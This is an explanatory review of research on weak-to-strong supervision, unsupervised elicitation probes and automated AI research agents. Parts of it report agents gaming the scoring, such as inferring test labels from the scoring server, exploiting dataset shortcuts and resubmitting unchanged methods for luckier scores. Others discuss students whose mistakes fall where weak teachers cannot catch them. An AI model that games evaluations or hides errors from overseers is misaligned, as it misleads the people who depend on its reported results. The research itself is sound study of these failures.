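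He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and the danger with a short calculation. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference version of the model. If each round started from the current model and fully optimized the reward, p would become

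p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose β is 1 and the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, more often than any other. After three rounds, it gives that answer 93% of the time. But if the model starts with a wrong answer at 40% and the right one at 35%, the wrong answer rises to 93% and the right one falls to 4%. Real training shifts the probabilities in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round. He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and its probability keeps rising, the model ends up giving only that answer.

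Experiments on single problems fit this account. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding low entropy instead of using a vote. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

Five rewards based on votes or confidence were compared on the full DAPO set, and nearly all the settings tried eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How the models failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

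Over 600 steps, training with a vote was stable on 128 problems or fewer and collapsed on 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved results on separate competition problems, even though the 32 were chosen because the vote was nearly always wrong on them. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, so the model becomes certain of a few wrong answers without losing its general ability.

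*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives another reason why larger sets are dangerous. A change that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for one value, is rewarded on every problem, while a change specific to one problem is rewarded only on that problem, so the advantage of a shared shortcut grows with the number of problems. Correcting the imbalance in a network's answers did not solve this, because the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered. The batch threshold in the confidence loss corrects the same kind of imbalance, so it may not prevent every kind of collapse.

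Shafayat et al. recommend stopping training early, using a small validation set with true answers. He et al. propose using the collapse to test a model, because models that collapse later under this kind of training tend to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. Their test requires true answers, although they present it as needing none, because it measures the step at which fewer than 1% of the model's rewards match those that true answers would give.

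It is also unclear how much of the early improvement comes from the model's own judgement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled and cites evidence that some gains come from spurious rewards or from test material in the training data.

### Features more salient than the truth

Contrast-Consistent Search assumes that few things inside a model behave like truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this assumption can fail. If the prompt describes a character with an opinion, the probe may sort statements by whether the character agrees with them. The character agrees with exactly one statement in each pair, so the character's opinion fits both terms of the loss as well as the truth does.

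Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more methods and more realistic data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy for these methods because truth is often the most salient feature, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties and tested the methods on the pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

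They compared direct questions to the model with several kinds of probe, including Contrast-Consistent Search. They also tested bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples and then uses them as a guide for relabelling others over several rounds. They used this instead of Internal Coherence Maximization because earlier work had found it about as accurate with much less compute. They trained another probe on true labels from a very easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, hoping it would carry over to harder tasks.

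In the first test, the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. Canavan and colleagues added a distracting feature to one solution, chosen at random, so the feature carried no information about which was right.

| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution | Falls by more than 10 points |
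| One solution has extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The professor's opinion did the most harm, presumably because it is the most salient of the three features to the model. This resembles the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues. The model was more likely to follow the professor even though none of its training labels came from people who made the same mistake.

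A second dataset, LIAR, contains political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and all but combinations of many probes did so even when it asked whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, most methods sorted comments from news sites by toxicity about as well as by sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

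This matters for any method that protects a student's confident answers. On LIAR, a student could confidently judge a statement's political leaning, and even be right about it, while contradicting a correct weak label about the facts. Raising α would protect those answers. Weak labels contain some evidence about which question people are asking, and a method from 2026 combines them with Contrast-Consistent Search. But the labels would help less if the professor had also swayed the teacher.

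Subtracting the average activations removes the most salient difference between the paired statements, whether they end in "Yes" or "No", but the next most salient difference may still not be truth. To address this, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed grouping similar pairs first and subtracting the average within each group. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with the professor, it made no appreciable difference.

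### One-sided training sets and questions without an answer

In real uses, nobody knows how many training examples belong to each class, and the class of most interest may be very rare. Someone who wants to detect malicious code, for example, will mostly have harmless code to train on. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands written by an AI agent. Some sequences carried out an ordinary task, and the others also downloaded and ran dummy malware. They used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences, and tested whether each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

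When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparisons of numbers had an AUROC above 0.75, and it never used the unbalanced data. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one, for which Contrast-Consistent Search had reached 0.75 on balanced data. The test may also be easier than real detection. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have used signs of the weaker model instead of signs of an attack.

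The results on maths were less uniform. When every solution in the training set was correct, the unsupervised probes did much worse than on balanced data. The subtraction step could explain this, since a statement's ending then always reveals whether it is true. But the same argument applies when every solution is wrong, and there the probes did at least as well as on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising. A one-sided training set is evidently a risk, but its effect is hard to predict.

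The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims on questions that have no objectively right answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. The share would be close to 100% if all political claims had the same intermediate score, and 50% if the maths solutions and political claims had identical distributions of scores.

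All the methods without true labels for these questions stayed below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. A low share can have two causes. Bootstrapped prompting gave very confident answers to the political claims, while Contrast-Consistent Search mostly separated the political claims from the maths, which lowers the share even if its scores for those claims hardly vary. A probe trained on the right targets, including 0.5 for every political claim, did well, so the model's activations contained the information that the other methods missed.

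The model's confidence therefore didn't indicate which questions it could answer. A method that overrules the teacher whenever the student is confident would have done so as readily on questions of opinion as on arithmetic.

### What ensembles and easy labelled tasks added

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. They combined 128 or 256 different probes, hoping that some would find the right concept even if the most salient one was wrong, and weighted the probes either by agreement with the others or by accuracy on the easy number task. They also trained a single probe on the Contrast-Consistent Search loss together with true labels from the easy task. The easy labels were meant to rule out concepts such as political leaning, while the unlabelled questions kept the probe relevant to the harder task.

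Both approaches sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the tests. Combinations of probes were the only methods whose answers on LIAR matched factual correctness better than they matched political leaning when the prompt specified factual correctness. Weighting probes by their agreement with each other can fail if most of them agree on the wrong concept.

Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, and they did not test the confidence loss or any other weak-to-strong method. The confidence loss also trains the student on a teacher's labels, which may keep the student closer to the intended task. These experiments therefore show how a student can be confident about the wrong concept, but not how often this happens when it also learns from weak labels.

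They also had help that a real user would lack. They used true labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", and chose the layer where Contrast-Consistent Search worked best on ordinary maths problems. Without any true labels for the task, the failures would not have shown, because a probe that sorts statements by political leaning can still have a low loss, high confidence and consistent answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could test the method on real cases, so its weakness might stay hidden until it failed badly.

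### Students with a conflicting objective

In all of these tests, the student answers wrongly because it has learned the wrong concept or has no answer to give. A student could also know the right answer but give another because part of its training rewards that. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied where such mistakes occur. The teacher labelled which of two responses was more harmless, and the student trained on these labels together with a conflicting objective.

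In one version, the conflict came from training on human judgements of helpfulness, since the most helpful response is not always the most harmless. In the other, an extra loss rewarded harmful choices directly. If f is the probability the student gives to the harmless response being better and w is the weak label, the loss was

CE(f, w) + 0.5 × CE(f, 0) whenever f was below 0.5,

and CE(f, w) otherwise. This has almost the same form as the confidence loss, except that it reinforces only one of the two answers. In the simplified picture where the student fits each example separately, a student that leans towards the harmful response trains towards w/1.5. The weak label would have to be above 0.75 to change its answer. A rule that makes a student keep its own answers can therefore preserve harmful choices as easily as correct ones.

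Yang and colleagues compared each of these students with one trained only on the teacher's harmlessness labels. They took the test questions that this ordinary student got right and the student with the conflict got wrong. Their "deception score" is the share of these questions on which the strong model, when trained on correct labels, was confident of the right answer and the weak teacher was not. The confidence threshold was a probability of 0.75. A student's disagreement with its teacher should be most valuable on questions where only the strong model is confident, and these are also the questions where the teacher is least able to notice a mistake.

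In experiments with models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, almost every case had some new mistakes on these questions. The share of new mistakes that were on these questions grew as the gap between teacher and student widened.

The score doesn't measure intent to deceive, though, and it can rise without the student choosing where to make mistakes. Suppose a student is confident and right on 60 questions out of 100, and the teacher is unsure about 20 of those. If the conflict caused mistakes evenly across all questions, the score would be 20%. If a stronger student were confident and right on 80 questions, and the same teacher were unsure about 40 of those, the score would be 40%. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that stronger students hide their mistakes, but it does mean a larger share of the mistakes fall where the teacher can't catch them.

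Yang and colleagues also tried bootstrapping through a medium-sized model, which lowered the score somewhat, but most of the problem remained.

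## An automated search for better methods, and a trial at production scale

People designed all the methods described so far, usually by testing a few ideas on a few datasets. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which AI agents designed the methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to raise PGR for one pair of open models. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion.

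The researchers built three two-class tests. Each had some test questions similar to the training data and some from a different or harder source.

| Test | What the model judges | Training and similar test data | Different test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two responses is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether an answer is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 |
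| Coding | Whether a program is correct | Easier TACO problems | Harder TACO problems |

The main search used only the chat test. On the mathematics and coding tests, agents had found ways to get the answers without using either the weak labels or the student's knowledge, so the researchers used those tests only to check whether finished methods also worked there.

To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods: plain training on weak labels, training on the teacher's most confident labels, a form of unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat test. The confidence loss was not one of the four, so the study doesn't compare it directly with what the agents found.

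Each agent worked separately but could read the others' findings and copy their code. The agents had no correct labels and submitted their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score. The best score was 0.97 after five days, which took about 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' baseline code.

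People also chose each agent's starting direction. One, quoted in *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026), was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, and made less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that these agents still reached almost three times the human baseline. More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents given a fixed workflow went straight from a plan to full training, while agents without one often ran a small experiment first to see whether the idea was promising.

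### Setting disagreements aside

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. They don't identify the one that reached 0.97. The method with a PGR of 0.93 works as follows:

1. It trains a Contrast-Consistent Search probe, which needs no labels, on the student's activations. To decide which end of the probe's scale means "better response", it chooses the reading that matches most of the weak labels.
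2. It compares the probe's answer with the weak label on each training example and gives the example a weight.
3. It draws a new training set in which examples with a high weight appear more often, and trains the student on it for one pass. The labels are still the teacher's.
4. It refines the student further without any labels, rewarding answers that are confident and don't depend on the order of the two responses.
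5. It repeats all this with 16 random seeds and combines the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

If the probe and the teacher agree, an example's weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and a multiplier of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they disagree, so the student sees the example about 13 times as often when they agree.

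Agreement between the probe and the teacher can be good evidence that a label is right. If the probe is right on 80% of examples, the teacher is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62% of examples. Of those shared labels, 90% are right. The benefit shrinks if they make the same mistakes.

The refinement in step 4 makes small random changes to the student's weights, tests each change in both directions on 200 unlabelled training examples, and moves towards whichever direction scores better. Let a₁ be the student's probability that response A is better when A comes first, and a₂ its probability that A is better when B comes first. The score on one example is

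(1 − |a₁ − a₂|) × |2a₁ − 1|.

| Student's behaviour | a₁ | a₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in either order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Prefers B in either order | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever comes first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The teacher has no influence at this stage, much as in the confidence loss with α set to 1. The swap test discourages a student from always choosing the first response, just as the batch threshold in the confidence loss discourages it from always answering "yes" or always answering "no". But the first two rows have the same score, so the refinement doesn't favour the right answer over the wrong one, and a student that always preferred the longer response could get a perfect score.

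The agents' method differs from the confidence loss mainly in timing. The confidence loss reinforces the student's answers on disputed examples while the student is still learning from the weak labels. The agents' method first trains the student with most disputed examples left out, then reinforces whatever it has learned from the rest.

EleutherAI had tried something similar to the weighting when it discarded the 10% of weak labels that a probe most strongly contradicted, but saw no improvement. The agents' version discounts every contradicted label and adds the refinement and the 16 seeds. The 0.93 score is for the whole combination, so it isn't clear how much the treatment of disagreements contributed.

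### Estimating where the teacher is unreliable

The second method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates whether the student or the teacher is right on each example. It calculates a posterior, a probability based on both the student's initial prediction and the teacher's label.

The method first prompts the untrained student to choose between the two responses, using several wordings and both orders. The average strength of the student's preference gives a prior probability that response A is better, before taking the weak label into account. The method then estimates the teacher's error rates from four features of the example: the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies with the wording, and whether the two models agree.

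Suppose the prior for A is 0.8 and the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on examples like this one, it would choose B with a probability of 0.1 if A were better and 0.9 if B were better. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A is better) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The new training label favours B, the teacher's choice. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.73 and the student keeps its answer. At 50%, the teacher's choice carries no information, so the label equals the student's prior of 0.8.

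The table compares these labels with the confidence loss for α = 0.75, a threshold of 0.5 and a weak label that is a definite "B".

| Student's probability for A | Posterior, teacher right 90% of the time | Posterior, teacher right 60% of the time | Target in the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The confidence loss gives every row the same target, regardless of how sure the student is or how reliable the teacher is. With the posterior, the student keeps its answer only if the probability it gives that answer is higher than the teacher's chance of being right. This assumes the teacher is equally reliable whichever response is better.

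Burns and colleagues tried a similar method in 2023, multiplying the two models' probabilities. Their version does the same calculation but uses the probability the teacher assigns to its label as the measure of its reliability, and it updates the target continually as the student learns. The agents' method calculates the labels first and then trains the student on them, in two rounds. In each round, it uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and recalculate the labels. The student has already learned from the weak labels by then, so the same label can count more than once.

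The method estimates the teacher's error rates without correct labels by finding the rates that make the observed weak labels most likely, given the student's prior. It therefore measures the teacher against the student. Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 similar examples, and the teacher prefers B on 80 of them. If the prior is right, B is better on only about 10, so the teacher must be wrong on at least 70 of the other 90. The method would estimate a very high error rate for the teacher on such examples, even if B were better on all 100. The posterior is therefore only as good as the student's prior, and a confidently wrong student would still overrule a teacher that is mostly right.

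### Simpler methods that did nearly as well

A third method, which reached 0.75, uses the student's embeddings rather than its answers. Embeddings are the lists of numbers the pretrained model uses to represent each example. A weak label gets a high score if a simple classifier can predict it from the embedding and if similar examples have the same label. Scores are also higher for examples in densely populated regions and for examples on which the teacher is moderately unsure. The student then trains on the weak labels of the top-scoring half.

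This should remove isolated mistakes but not a consistent one, such as a preference for responses with bullet points, because similar examples would share it.

The simplest of the five methods trains the student first on the half of the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached 0.68, three times the best human result, even though the human baselines had included training on confident labels. Perhaps the second stage makes a very large difference, or the researchers had not found good settings for their version. Hundreds of hours of scoring may also have tuned the method to these test questions.

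### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two methods from the chat search to mathematics and coding. They could tune the settings but not change the methods. The best method from the search reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

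They attribute the failure to the second method relying heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on coding than on mathematics. They don't name the method, but this description fits the posterior method well. In the Bayes calculation, an unsure student would give priors near 0.5, and the posterior would mostly follow the teacher. The student's predictions would make the result worse than that only if they were confident and wrong.

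The production trial tested the posterior method on preferences between helpful responses, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training infrastructure. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the method in this trial as the agents' most effective. But according to the full study, the trial used the posterior method, which scored 0.78 in the search, while a different method reached 0.97.

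The trial failed because the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. If the student gives A a probability of 0.52, it can override the teacher's label only where the teacher is right less than 52% of the time. Almost all the new labels would agree with the old ones, so training on them would differ little from ordinary training.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the problem was how they elicited the model's preferences, not a basic limit of the method. They had asked the model to choose "A" or "B" in a single token, and had not tried letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to longer continuations. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that a better way of asking would have produced preferences that were both stronger and right. Faint preferences are easy to detect because they show up in the student's predictions before any training, but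 strong preferences for the wrong answer would look like success until someone checked them against correct labels.

The choice of chat data is another reason to be careful about transfer. Le and colleagues also used HelpSteer3, and found that reward models could do well on the dataset they were trained on and poorly on other preferences. To address this, they penalize the student for moving its internal activations far from those of the pretrained model. The penalty preserves the student's representations but lets its answers change. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons that measured gains on the same dataset or on others. However, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with this penalty scored 2.6 points below its teacher on another set of helpfulness comparisons.

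### How true labels got into the search

The search used true labels indirectly, although the agents had no access to them. The server calculated every PGR from true labels, and agents could ask for as many scores as they wanted. An agent that tried two methods and kept the one with the higher PGR was therefore using the true labels to choose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set.

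Part of the problem is luck. Suppose 100 methods are equally good, but chance moves each measured PGR up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will on average be about 0.12 too high. That alone could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but some agents increased the effect of luck by training the same method with many random seeds and keeping the model with the best score. They then used that model to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.

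Agents also exploited patterns in the datasets. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often right, so an agent could do well without using the teacher. Some agents used the scoring server to work out individual test labels. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours.

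Anthropic states that it detected and disqualified these entries. This deals with the clear violations but not with the effect of choosing among legitimate methods by their scores, which influenced every method the search produced. Test questions from different sources aren't a complete safeguard either, because in mathematics and coding some methods that relied on dataset patterns also did well on those questions.

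Repeated scoring does not always produce misleading results, though. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents developed ordinary supervised models on eight datasets and received a validation score after each attempt. The validation scores stayed close to the scores on separate questions the agents never saw. When the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, they did just as well or slightly better.

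Limiting feedback to one bit also makes it possible to prove a limit on overfitting. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, the improvements could have come in about 14 million possible orders, which limits how many different models the feedback could have led to. With 5,000 validation questions, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the final model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. In the classification experiments that used this kind of feedback, the actual differences were at most 1.9 points.

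Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points in the search, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen questions. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of each method in at most 128 tokens, but no access to validation scores. The fresh agent failed to match any of the 38 inflated results, but it matched 58 of the other 64. A lucky seed or a memorized answer can't fit into a short description the way a real improvement usually can.

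This would be a useful test of the 0.97. Some indirect evidence already supports that figure, since the best method from a search on chat also worked on mathematics. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also found that the agents' code grew more complex early in the search and then levelled off while PGR kept rising, so the later gains did not come from adding more and more tricks. They could still have come from choosing better seeds, which doesn't make the code longer.

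Even if the 0.97 is accurate, the missing validation set remains a problem, because the agents needed true labels to discover which method worked. Bertran and colleagues show that an agent can find a good method with only one bit of feedback per attempt. This makes the problem look larger, because it means a search can depend heavily on true labels without overfitting to them. The mixed results on coding and Sonnet 4 matter so much because a finished method had to work somewhere new.

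### Later searches with stricter scoring

Some of the same researchers later changed the scoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent was scored on several benchmarks and got zero if any of them failed to improve. The agents never saw the test examples, and the researchers checked the results on one further benchmark that they had not told the agents about. A separate model read each method's code before it ran.

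The top method for each of the ten problems also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their results did not generalize, which suggests that searching on a single chat test was a weakness of the earlier study. Some agents still cheated under the stricter rules, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. The researchers also acknowledge that their best result for each problem is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

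The later study had a more successful trial at production scale. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents searched on the large model itself, so success didn't depend on transferring a method from a 4-billion-parameter model. The result supports automated search on large models. But the agents were optimizing benchmarks with known scoring rules, and no weak teacher was labelling the data, so the trial didn't test how to settle a disagreement between a student and its teacher.

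Wen, Qiu and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong training will work generally enough for people to train AI systems to do research on problems whose results nobody can score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that this is safe. They cite the April study as a case in which people still chose the measure and agents only optimized it. They argue that the hard part is judging whether success on a measure like PGR carries over to the task people care about, and that people make systematic errors when they judge this. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers could make matters worse, because the remaining mistakes would be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.
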